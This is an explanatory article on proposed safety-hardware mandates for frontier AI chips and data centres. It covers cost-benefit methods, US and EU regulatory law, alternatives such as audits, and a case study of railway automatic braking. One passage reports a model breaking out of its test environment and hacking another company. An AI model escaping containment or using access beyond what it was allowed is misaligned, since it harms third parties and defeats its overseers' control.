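# Mandatory safety hardware for frontier AI and its disputed costs and benefits

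## What an equipment mandate is and why its value is disputed

An equipment mandate is a legal duty to install or maintain a specified device, or equipment that performs a specified function. Lawmakers and researchers now propose such duties for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a few firms train using very large amounts of computing power. Much as in older industries, the government can require these firms to install a device whose price engineers can estimate in advance. The public benefits from a lower chance of a disaster that might not happen even without the device.

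A mandate is one of several policy tools. A performance standard sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A government can also offer firms money or other incentives. In its working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended public funding for research on chip security features and a promise to exempt chips with approved features from new export restrictions. A chipmaker could decline both offers but could not decline a mandate, so whether the device is worth its price matters much more under a mandate.

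### Safety hardware, chips and data centres

Safety hardware is physical equipment and its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that a firm installs to prevent, detect or stop dangerous operation. For AI, much of it would sit in or around AI chips, which are processors built to train and run AI models. Firms usually install these chips by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that provide the power, cooling and network links they need.

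Similar hardware is already common. CNAS cites the iPhone mechanism that blocks unauthorised applications and the system Google uses to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The AI proposals are more demanding, because the person holding the chip may be the one the device is meant to stop. CNAS cautions that engineers do not typically design commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and it expects that the technology would need considerable hardening before it could serve this purpose.

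It also matters whether the equipment acts on a model's training or its deployment. In training, thousands of chips joined by fast links work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Deployment is the use of the finished model to answer requests from the public or carry out tasks for a business. A single request needs far fewer chips than a training run, and copies of the model can run in many buildings at once. A device may therefore affect one stage heavily and the other hardly at all. For example, CNAS describes a cap on fast communication between chips, intended to stop exported chips from working together to train a frontier model. A finished model that needs only a small group of chips could still run under such a cap.

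Three types of equipment are under discussion. Location checks, the approach of the US Chip Security Act, require a chip to respond to signals from servers in known places. The delay in the response limits how far the chip can be from those servers. Chips that verify or refuse workloads can prove what kind of job they have run, or slow down and stop when a job exceeds what a licence allows. Shutdown and containment equipment in data centres would let an operator halt a dangerous model or confine it to a closed system.

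### The arithmetic of net benefit

Cost-benefit analysis is a comparison of a rule's total costs and benefits to society, in money where possible. Its central quantity is net benefit, the present value of the benefits minus the present value of the costs:

Net benefit = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefit and cost in year t, r is the yearly discount rate, and the sum runs over the life of the equipment. The benefit of a safety device is an expected value. If the device lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from p₀ to p₁, and the disaster would cost L, the benefit in that year is (p₀ − p₁) × L.

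If a device costs $60 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 1%, it saves an expected $100 million a year and leaves society $40 million a year better off. If the chance falls only to 1.5%, the expected saving is $50 million and society loses $10 million a year. The device breaks even if it cuts the chance by 0.6 percentage points. Two competent analysts could easily differ by more than that about a type of accident that nobody has yet seen, and so give the government opposite advice even if they agreed on the price of the device, the size of the loss and the method.

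It would take a long time to settle the dispute from experience. At a 2% yearly chance of disaster, and if each year is independent of the last, ten years pass without one about 82% of the time. At 1%, the figure is about 90%. A decade without a disaster is likely whether or not the device works, so it is weak evidence for either side. The $100 million is also an average. In any given year the loss is either nothing or $10 billion, while the $60 million is spent every year.

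A discount rate is used to convert future costs into today's terms, because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar later. Its owner can invest it, and most people would rather have money sooner. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews American regulations, gives an example. At a rate of 7%, a cost of $200 million that begins in 2025 counts as $187 million in 2024 terms ($200 million divided by 1.07). Each further year means another division by 1.07.

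For the device at $60 million a year, discounting changes the size of the net benefit but not its sign, because costs and benefits arrive together. Ten years of a $40 million gain, counted at the end of each year, have a present value of about $281 million at 7% and $359 million at 2%. But hardware tends to cost most at the beginning. Firms might instead pay $800 million on the first day and nothing afterwards, for a device that yields the same $100 million a year for ten years. At 2%, those benefits have a present value of about $898 million, so the mandate has a net benefit of about $98 million. At 7%, they are worth about $702 million, and the mandate has a net loss of about $98 million. The discount rate matters even more for a distant disaster. A $10 billion loss thirty years from now has a present value of about $5.5 billion at 2% and $1.3 billion at 7%.

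The discount rate is a choice, and American officials have gone back and forth on it. The White House budget office sets out its instructions for such analyses in Circular A-4. A 2023 draft revision proposed a rate of 1.7%. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* recounts how the economist Kip Viscusi urged the office to raise it. The final version adopted a default of 2.0%, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) traces this and the other changes. An executive order (White House, 2025) then directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. A mandate with heavy early costs could have passed under one set of instructions and failed under another, though none of the changes concerned a particular device.

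Where a disaster would kill people, the analyst also needs a money figure for the risk of death. The value of a statistical life is the sum that people are willing to pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has since risen with prices and real incomes. The figure measures how people trade money against small risks to themselves, not what a named person's life is worth or what anyone would pay to rescue someone from certain death.

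At that figure, the $10 billion loss in the example equals a little over 700 deaths with no other damage. The value placed on a life can therefore also change whether a device is worth its cost. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission once proposed doubling the adult figure for children, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites Viscusi's objection that the commission's approach had "no sound rationale". If the 700 victims were children and the doubled figure applied, the loss would be about $20 billion. The device that cut the risk by half a percentage point would then save $100 million a year, enough to cover its cost.

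### Why the dispute takes a regular political form

The people who take part in these disputes over numbers are not a random sample. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A benefit that reaches everyone, such as cleaner air or a lower risk of disaster, also reaches people who did nothing to bring it about. Each person can therefore leave the effort to others, and if most people do this, the effort never happens. Olson made exceptions for cases where there is coercion or some similar device, and for cases where, in words that Ostrom quotes, "the number of individuals in a group is quite small".

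In the worked example, a benefit of $100 million a year spread over 300 million people gives each person about 33 cents, which is too little to make any citizen write a letter. The $60 million cost, divided among five firms, is $12 million each. The firms also face a free-rider problem, since defeating the mandate would help all five no matter who paid for the campaign. But if a campaign costs $1 million and is likely to succeed, any one of them would gain by paying for it alone.

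Each firm loses the same $12 million whether the device cuts the risk by a full point or by half a point, so it has the same reason to fight the mandate in both cases. Outsiders therefore can't judge the net benefit by how strongly firms oppose the rule. The firms may still be right, and they usually know more than anyone else about what the equipment would cost.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, turned the point into a classification. He wanted to test the theory that regulated industries capture their regulators, which he thought misguided, and sent students to study how agencies actually worked; as Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts, he developed his own account in the closing chapter of the 1980 book that came out of that work. The classification rests on whether a change in policy concentrates or disperses its costs and its benefits, as Gustavsson (1980),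 in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, explains. A teaching slide, Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), arranges the four combinations as a grid:

| | Concentrated benefits | Dispersed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Dispersed costs** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A safety mandate on a few firms belongs at the top right. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to take up the cause of a public that will not organise itself. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick's 1998 essay on American environmental law, describes how this works. Legislators can ignore voters who are not paying attention, but only until someone alerts those voters. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader never organised consumers in large numbers. He labelled votes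 in Congress as for or against the consumer, the press spread the labels, and challengers used them at the next election. After he had done this several times, the threat was enough. Environmental groups copied him with a list of the worst legislators, called the Dirty Dozen.

An entrepreneur of this sort needs an occasion, ideally a visible accident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after a model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company. But Melnick recalls Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that most regulatory laws come out of brief bursts of political agitation, after which public attention drifts away and the agency, left alone with the industry, slowly gives in to it. This is a practical worry for safety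 hardware, which needs upkeep and inspection long after the news coverage has ended.

Both theories have been criticized. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist, objects that empirical research has often found larger groups more active, which she says makes sense because they have more resources and more potential contributors. Melnick judges Olson and Bernstein "seriously incomplete". By their reasoning, most of the environmental groups founded around 1970 should have withered. Many did, but several grew rich and influential, and American firms ended up spending enormous sums on pollution control. Part of the explanation is that people give small amounts to causes they believe in, even when doing so isn't in their narrow self-interest.

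Firms do not always resist regulation, and the best-documented exception is close to an equipment mandate. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act in a way that pushed power stations towards scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from chimney gases. Environmentalists had won the provision in alliance with eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who stood to lose customers if power stations could comply by burning cleaner coal from elsewhere. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, whose study of the episode Melnick relies on, concluded that the result was worse than the obvious alternatives for both the economy and the air. They also argued that the coal interests could not have won in Congress or at the Environmental Protection Agency without the environmentalists' support.

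## When the law requires benefits to exceed costs

A government may lawfully require a device whose costs exceed its benefits, unless the law authorizing the requirement says otherwise. In the United States, that law is the statute under which an agency acts. Much of the Clean Air Act, for instance, directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set pollution limits without comparing industry's costs with the monetary value of better health. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the duty to make that comparison comes from executive orders. These are instructions from the president to federal agencies, and they cannot override a statute.

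### Net benefit

President Reagan's 1981 order barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society would "outweigh" the potential costs. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which replaced it in 1993 and still governs federal rulemaking, is looser. It requires an agency to conclude that the benefits justify the costs, which the agency can do even when the net benefit in dollars is not positive. McCabe (2026), in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, quotes the order's instruction to count effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". Transport officials must explain either why a rule's benefits outweigh its costs or why the rule is warranted despite a negative result, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). The GW Regulatory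 Studies Center (2023) notes that the analysis informs the decision but does not determine it.

Under Circular A-4, an agency explains why a rule is needed, sets out the main alternatives, and estimates the costs and benefits of each against a baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule. The 2003 version, now back in force, uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, as American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* notes. The revoked 2023 version used a different rate. Febrizio and colleagues record that it also recommended a global point of view and allowed distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person.

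Losing the global view could matter a lot for AI. Under the 2003 circular, an agency focuses on effects on American citizens and residents and reports foreign effects separately. Suppose half of the $10 billion loss in the earlier example would fall abroad. A device that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1% would then save $50 million a year in the main estimate, less than its $60 million cost.

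Benefits without a dollar value can also carry less weight in practice. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting money values on the health gains from cutting ozone and fine particles, saying that the old figures implied more certainty than the evidence supported. McCabe, a former EPA official, objects that this leaves decision-makers with no clear way to compare benefits with costs. A safety device for frontier AI would face much the same problem from the start, because many analysts would hesitate to express its benefit in dollars.

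Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, adds a test based only on cost. For each new rule, an agency must identify at least ten existing rules for repeal and use the savings to offset the new rule's costs. Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that Executive Order 12866 remained the primary order and that they must still weigh benefits when deciding whether to regulate. But benefits, however large, do not count towards the offset. If a device costs $60 million a year for ten years, its present value cost is about $421 million at the 7% discount rate that Clark prescribes. An agency that required the device would generally need ten repeals and about $421 million in savings.

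Firms cannot enforce this test in court. The order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), specifies that it creates no right that a private party could assert against the government, and Executive Order 12866 has a similar clause. A company that wants a judge to strike down a mandate must rely on the statute or on the general law of administrative procedure.

### Feasibility, adequate protection and gross disproportion

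Some statutes require an agency to regulate as strictly as industry can manage. In the cotton dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), textile firms challenged a federal limit on dust that causes a lung disease in mill workers, arguing that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had to show a reasonable relation between the limit's costs and its benefits. The statute required the agency to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done". Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had already decided how to weigh costs against benefits by placing workers' health above everything except what would make that protection unachievable. The agency therefore had to show that the technology existed and that the industry could pay for it and remain viable.

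Before the feasibility test applies, however, the agency must find a significant risk, as a plurality of the Court had held a year earlier in a case about benzene. Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. An AI regulator under a similar statute would have little trouble showing that large developers could afford a device. It would struggle to show significant risk, because there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate the odds.

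American nuclear law goes further and excludes cost from consideration for one class of equipment. Under the backfit rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can normally require a change to a plant it has already approved only if it shows that the change would substantially increase protection and that this increase justifies the cost. The commission skips that analysis if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety a plant must meet to operate. A federal appeals court threw out the original 1985 rule because it could have let the commission consider cost when setting that minimum, and the commission rewrote the rule in 1988.

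Much therefore depends on how the commission classifies a device. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, it ordered plants to prepare portable pumps and generators as a matter of adequate protection. Its staff instead put filtered vents through a cost-benefit test. No fixed number defines "adequate", so the commission has wide discretion, and critics can fairly say that officials still weigh costs when they decide what counts as adequate.

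British law weighs the cost of safety measures against the risk, but favours safety. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner escapes the duty only by showing that the money, time and trouble of removing a risk are grossly disproportionate to it. There is no official ratio, but nuclear inspectors at the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s suggested that costs might reasonably reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers and up to ten times for high risks to the public.

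The same equipment can pass one test and fail another. The table shows the results for two devices that each cost $60 million a year, one expected to save $50 million a year and the other $5 million.

| Test | What decides the matter | Saving of $50 million | Saving of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Net benefit** | Whether benefits justify costs | Fails by $10 million, unless unpriced benefits make up the gap | Fails by $55 million, with the same proviso |
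| **Feasibility** | Whether the risk is significant and the industry can pay | Passes if the risk is significant | Passes if the risk is significant |
| **Adequate protection** | Whether minimum safety depends on the device | Required at any cost if it does | Required at any cost if it does |
| **Gross disproportion** | Whether cost far exceeds the risk removed | Required, at 1.2 times the benefit | Probably not required, at 12 times the benefit |

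### How courts check an agency's reasoning

American judges do not usually recalculate an agency's costs and benefits. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the leading case on those words concerns safety equipment. In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. It assumed that most new cars would have airbags and expected the requirement to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for almost all new cars, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave unused. The department concluded that it could no longer be sure of the benefits and withdrew the requirement.

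In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the department had not adequately explained its decision. All nine justices agreed that it should have considered requiring airbags alone, an obvious response to the weakness of the belts. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, since an automatic belt stays in place unless someone detaches it. The Court accepted that serious uncertainty could justify a decision not to regulate, but the agency had to connect the uncertainty to evidence. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could not defend a chip mandate, or a refusal to issue one, merely by pointing out that the risk is uncertain.

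In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power stations. Congress had told the agency to regulate them if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to take into account later when it set the limits. It estimated that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year, and that the benefits it could price from cutting the toxic pollutants were worth $4 million to $6 million a year. Reductions in other pollutants, mainly fine particles, were worth another $37 billion to $90 billion. Justice Scalia's majority opinion did not require a formal analysis that put costs and benefits in money. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the EPA had considered cost at every later stage, when it could know much more about what the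 limits would require.

The two cases leave an agency considerable freedom in how it weighs the evidence. They are less helpful to a company whose real complaint is that the agency misjudged the probability of a disaster.

### Choosing a device or a result

*Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) notes that Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible. The usual argument for this is that a firm knows its equipment better than officials do and will find the cheapest way to reach the required result. A prescribed device is easier to inspect, but requiring it can lock in poor technology. The two kinds of rule can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a federal appeals court observed that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from one requiring lights.

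The airbag rule shows why a regulator might still prescribe the device. The 1977 standard let carmakers choose between technologies, and they chose the cheaper one, which worked only if owners left it connected. A performance standard works best when inspectors can test the result that matters. Inspectors can crash-test cars repeatedly, but they cannot observe how often a chip lock would have prevented an AI disaster, so they would have to test something narrower, such as resistance to tampering.

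The proposed AI Kill Switch Act leans towards a performance standard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems, and rules from the Department of Homeland Security would be due 90 days after enactment. Developers could meet that requirement with software, power controls or special hardware. The Chip Security Act comes closer to prescribing a specific function, since it would require chips to support location checks.

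Either kind of rule may rest on a mistaken estimate. Lawmakers can limit the damage in several ways, including phased deadlines, which let them learn from early installations. After its defeat in State Farm, the Transportation Department required automatic protection in 10% of new cars in the first year, then 25%, 40% and finally all of them. The schedule gave manufacturers time to improve airbags and the public time to accept them. Deadlines can also be too optimistic, as Congress found when railways could not finish installing automatic braking on time.

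Exemptions remove cases where a device would cost too much for what it achieves. The kill switch bill would cover only systems whose training costs more than $100 million in computing. If an operator offers the system to others, the system must also have brought in at least $500 million the previous year. A revenue threshold spares small firms, but it can also exempt a dangerous model that has not yet made any money.

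A review or expiry clause forces legislators to reconsider a requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft whose audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Such a clause is better at correcting mistakes about costs than mistakes about benefits. After three years Congress would have invoices and records of breakdowns, but three years without a disaster would be very little evidence that a device works, since even a decade without one is weak evidence. An approaching expiry date may also discourage firms from investing in hardware that takes years to design.

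### Export controls and European proportionality

A mandate on AI chips may never face the court tests described above. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts government actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's main requirements for public notice and comment and from its provisions for judicial review. The Commerce Department often invites comments on its export rules anyway, but a chipmaker could not bring an ordinary State Farm challenge against the department for ignoring a cheaper device. The chipmaker could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

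Review inside the executive branch is harder to avoid. The foreign-affairs exemption in Executive Order 12866 does not cover exports of non-defence goods, so White House officials can still examine the costs of a rule on commercial chips. Executive Order 14192 exempts rules issued for a national security or foreign affairs function, but Clark reads the security exemption narrowly. On that reading, an agency needs a benefit-cost analysis showing that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit, and the White House must agree that the usual procedures do not suit the rule. An agency may therefore have to analyse costs and benefits to avoid the order's ten-for-one rule.

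The government has already used these powers against AI developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rulemaking. The argument for it is that a government that suspects an immediate security threat can't wait a year for public comments.

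Congress could also impose the duty itself, and no executive order requires Congress to show a net benefit. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that no committee still objected to adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

The European Union's founding treaties set a general requirement of proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose excessive burdens in relation to that aim. The EU's highest court gives legislators wide latitude on complex questions and generally strikes down a law only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The test includes considering less burdensome alternatives, as Circular A-4 does, but doesn't require adding up costs and benefits in money.

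The EU AI Act of 2024 applies proportionality by imposing heavier duties for greater risks. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The act does not prescribe a particular chip or enclosure. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, it calls for human oversight in proportion to the risk, including, where appropriate, a stop button or similar procedure. If a European regulator wanted to require special hardware for a frontier model, the developer could argue that software controls or outside audits would provide the same protection at lower cost.

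### Alternatives to an equipment mandate

Audits are the most developed of these alternatives. The June draft would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. An Illinois law will soon require outside audits too. Auditors can examine a developer's whole operation and adapt as models change, whereas a chip can run only the checks designed into it. But auditors visit only periodically, and their independence depends partly on who pays them. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the hostile reaction to a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

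State transparency laws cost less than hardware mandates and require less of developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma about evidence: acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Incident reports would give a later legislature better data for a cost-benefit analysis of hardware. But reporting alone doesn't prevent incidents, and the data would come too late if one of those incidents were a catastrophe.

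The federal FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, combines several of these tools. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which vary with the size of the developer. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties in these areas. A November outline from Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, would let stricter state laws stand, but no bill text had followed by late November.

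The June draft on which the bill is based defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, which a cost-benefit analyst would also need.

Under liability, the developer chooses its own precautions and pays if its negligence causes harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A court therefore applies the net benefit test after the harm has occurred. The main weakness of liability for AI is that a firm cannot pay more than it has. A developer with $3 billion in assets, facing a possible $10 billion judgment, would gain only $30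 million a year from cutting the risk by one percentage point. It would decline to buy the $60 million device even though society would gain $100 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap if insurers were willing to price the risk.

Self-regulation requires the least from the government. The White House accord of September 2026, reported by the Associated Press, commits six technology companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a stronger version modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that this body works only because a federal agency supervises it and nearly a century of securities law supports it.

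An analyst has to compare an equipment mandate with these alternatives and with combinations of them. Suppose that audits cost $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1.4%. Their net benefit is $50 million, compared with $40 million for the device, which costs $60 million and cuts the chance to 1%. If the device and the audits would catch mostly the same problems, so that using both still leaves a 1% chance, adding the device to the audits brings $40 million in benefits for $60 million in costs and isn't worthwhile. If the device instead halves whatever risk the audits leave, the chance falls to 0.7%. The device then adds $70 million in benefits, and using both is the best option.

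## A full case: automatic braking on American railways

In 2008 Congress ordered railways to install positive train control without comparing it with the alternatives. The system automatically stops a train when the driver is about to pass a red signal, exceed a speed limit or enter a stretch of track where people are working. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth, but the law still required it. The railways finished installing it in December 2020, five years after the original deadline.

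### The device and the campaign for it

The system links a computer on the locomotive to trackside equipment and the office that directs the trains. The computer receives the speed limits ahead and the train's permission to occupy each stretch of track. It calculates the train's stopping distance and applies the brakes if the driver does not. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors, almost all railways were adding the system to their existing signals. Drivers still follow the signals, and the computer applies the brakes only after a mistake.

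Automatic braking is meant to prevent derailments and collisions, but most deaths on American railways have other causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) counts 7,695 deaths in the ten years to February 2016. Trespassers accounted for 58% of them and accidents at level crossings for 37%. Only 75 of the dead were passengers, and only some of those passengers died in derailments or collisions.

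The pressure for automatic braking came from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. It first asked the regulator to study the idea in 1970, after two commuter trains collided head-on in Connecticut, killing four people. In 1990 it put the idea on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems*, the regulator examined the idea in 1994, 1999 and 2004, and concluded each time that railway safety alone could not justify a mandate. It instead helped pay for prototypes and hoped the railways would adopt the system voluntarily.

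At Congress's request, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004) counted savings to railways and their customers as well as the benefits of fewer accidents. It relied on a contractor, Zeta-Tech, to estimate these savings. The more ambitious of its two designs, a stand-alone system, would cost the railways $2.0 billion to $3.7 billion and bring society benefits of $2.1 billion to $3.9 billion a year. Fewer railway accidents made up less than 1% of that benefit. Almost all the rest assumed that better information about where trains were would let dispatchers run them more punctually, that customers who trusted the arrival times would hold smaller stocks and move freight from lorries to trains, and that fewer lorries would mean fewer road deaths. No working system had yet achieved this. The railways disputed the figures, and the regulator declined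 to endorse them.

### Chatsworth and the statute

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people and injured more than 100. Investigators blamed the driver, who had apparently been texting. That section of track had no automatic system to stop his train.

A bill to require positive train control was already before Congress. Its sponsors had introduced it after a 2005 collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, where a ruptured tank car released chlorine gas that killed nine people. The Chatsworth crash sped up its passage, and it became law as the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October, 34 days after the crash. The act required railways to install the system by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger services and on busy freight lines that carried gases poisonous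 to inhale, about 70,000 miles of track in all. It defined the system by the accidents it had to prevent and let the railways and their regulator choose the technology.

### The regulator's calculation

The regulator still had to publish a cost-benefit analysis, although the result could not change the core of the rule. Roskind (2009), in *Positive Train Control Systems Regulatory Impact Analysis*, wrote that the costs "would far exceed the benefits" but that the act required the agency to issue the rule anyway.

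Roskind, an economist at the agency, estimated the benefits from the accident record. Ordinary accidents that the system could have prevented cost about $64 million a year. The database largely missed the rare disasters, so he added them separately. Five had occurred in 40 years, killing 106 people. He had detailed costs for two of them, $383 million for Chatsworth and $189 million for Graniteville, an average of $16.8 million per death, including injuries and damage. At that average, the five disasters cost $1.78 billion, or about $45 million a year.

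The two kinds of accident together cost about $109 million a year. Roskind assumed that earlier safety measures had already eliminated a quarter of this cost and that the new system would prevent 80% of the rest. That left a benefit of $65 million a year, including about four lives saved, compared with $816 million a year for maintenance alone.

The final analysis gave these present values over 20 years, with the ratio of costs to safety benefits in brackets:

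| | 7% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety benefits** | $440 million | $674 million |
| **Low cost estimate** | $6.7 billion (15 to 1) | $9.3 billion (14 to 1) |
| **Expected cost** | $9.5 billion (22 to 1) | $13.2 billion (20 to 1) |
| **High cost estimate** | $16.2 billion (37 to 1) | $22.5 billion (33 to 1) |

In its July 2009 proposal, the agency had estimated costs of $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion and safety benefits of $608 million, both at a 7% discount rate, so the costs were about 12 to 28 times the benefits. The cost estimate then fell because the final rule was less strict for passenger routes with little freight traffic, while a revised study of accident costs lowered the benefit estimate by more than a quarter.

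The discount rate hardly changes the ratio of costs to benefits, because more than half of the cost was maintenance, which was spread over the years as the benefits were. The rate can decide the outcome when firms pay for a device up front. The cost assumptions matter far more here, though even the most favourable combination of assumptions leaves costs at 14 times the benefits. The agency valued each death avoided at $6 million. For the benefits to equal the expected cost at a 7% discount rate, that value would have had to be about $183 million, with the values for injuries raised in proportion.

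GAO found that some of the data in the analysis were up to ten years old, and it had little confidence in the precision of the estimates. It still agreed that costs were likely to exceed benefits. An error large enough to reverse a ratio of 20 to 1 would have been hard to miss in decades of accident records.

Costs did matter where the statute left the regulator a choice. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2010 rule went further than the act because it could have required the system on lines that would no longer carry passengers or poisonous gases by the deadline. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, sued, and the agency agreed in a settlement to propose dropping the provision. The agency's *Positive Train Control Systems (RRR)* (2012) removed about 10,000 miles from the likely network. At a 7% discount rate, the agency expected this to save $620 million and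 give up $27 million in safety benefits.

### The dispute over business benefits

On the regulator's own figures, the mandate's benefits could have exceeded its costs only if they included savings to railways and their customers. Roskind left these savings out of the main estimate because nobody had shown they were achievable, but he tested their effect in an appendix. He assumed that the railways would spend another $150 million on software for dispatching and fuel management, and that the savings would begin in 2017 and reach full size in 2022.

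At a 3% discount rate, these gains were worth a net $14.1 billion over 20 years. Together with the safety benefits, they would cover the expected cost. At 7% they were worth only $6.3 billion, which left a shortfall of about $2.8 billion, and the system needed 25 years to pay for itself. The discount rate does decide the result in this calculation, because the railways would pay for years before the gains arrived.

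The estimates came from parties with something to gain or lose. The regulator had funded the work behind Zeta-Tech's claims of large benefits, which *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (Resor, Smith and Patel, 2004) also presented. The railways' association responded with a study by the consultants Oliver Wyman that denied any substantial business benefits (Progressive Railroading, 2010). It also warned that the mandate could take money from other safety technology. A month later the Chlorine Institute, whose members ship the gas by rail, submitted a study that accused the regulator of vastly understating the benefits. The institute worried that railways would pass much of the bill to chemical shippers (Progressive Railroading, 2010), and larger benefits to the railways would weaken their case for doing so.

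Roskind thought the railways' behaviour contradicted what they said. Several were already developing the system and would probably have continued without the law, which suggested that they expected to profit from it. But if the system was profitable, it is unclear why Congress needed to require it. The 2004 study offers a possible answer: it estimated that the railways would keep less than 6% of the total benefits, because competition would force them to pass most of their savings on to customers. A railway might then refuse an investment that was good for the country as a whole, though this argument works only if the total benefits were real.

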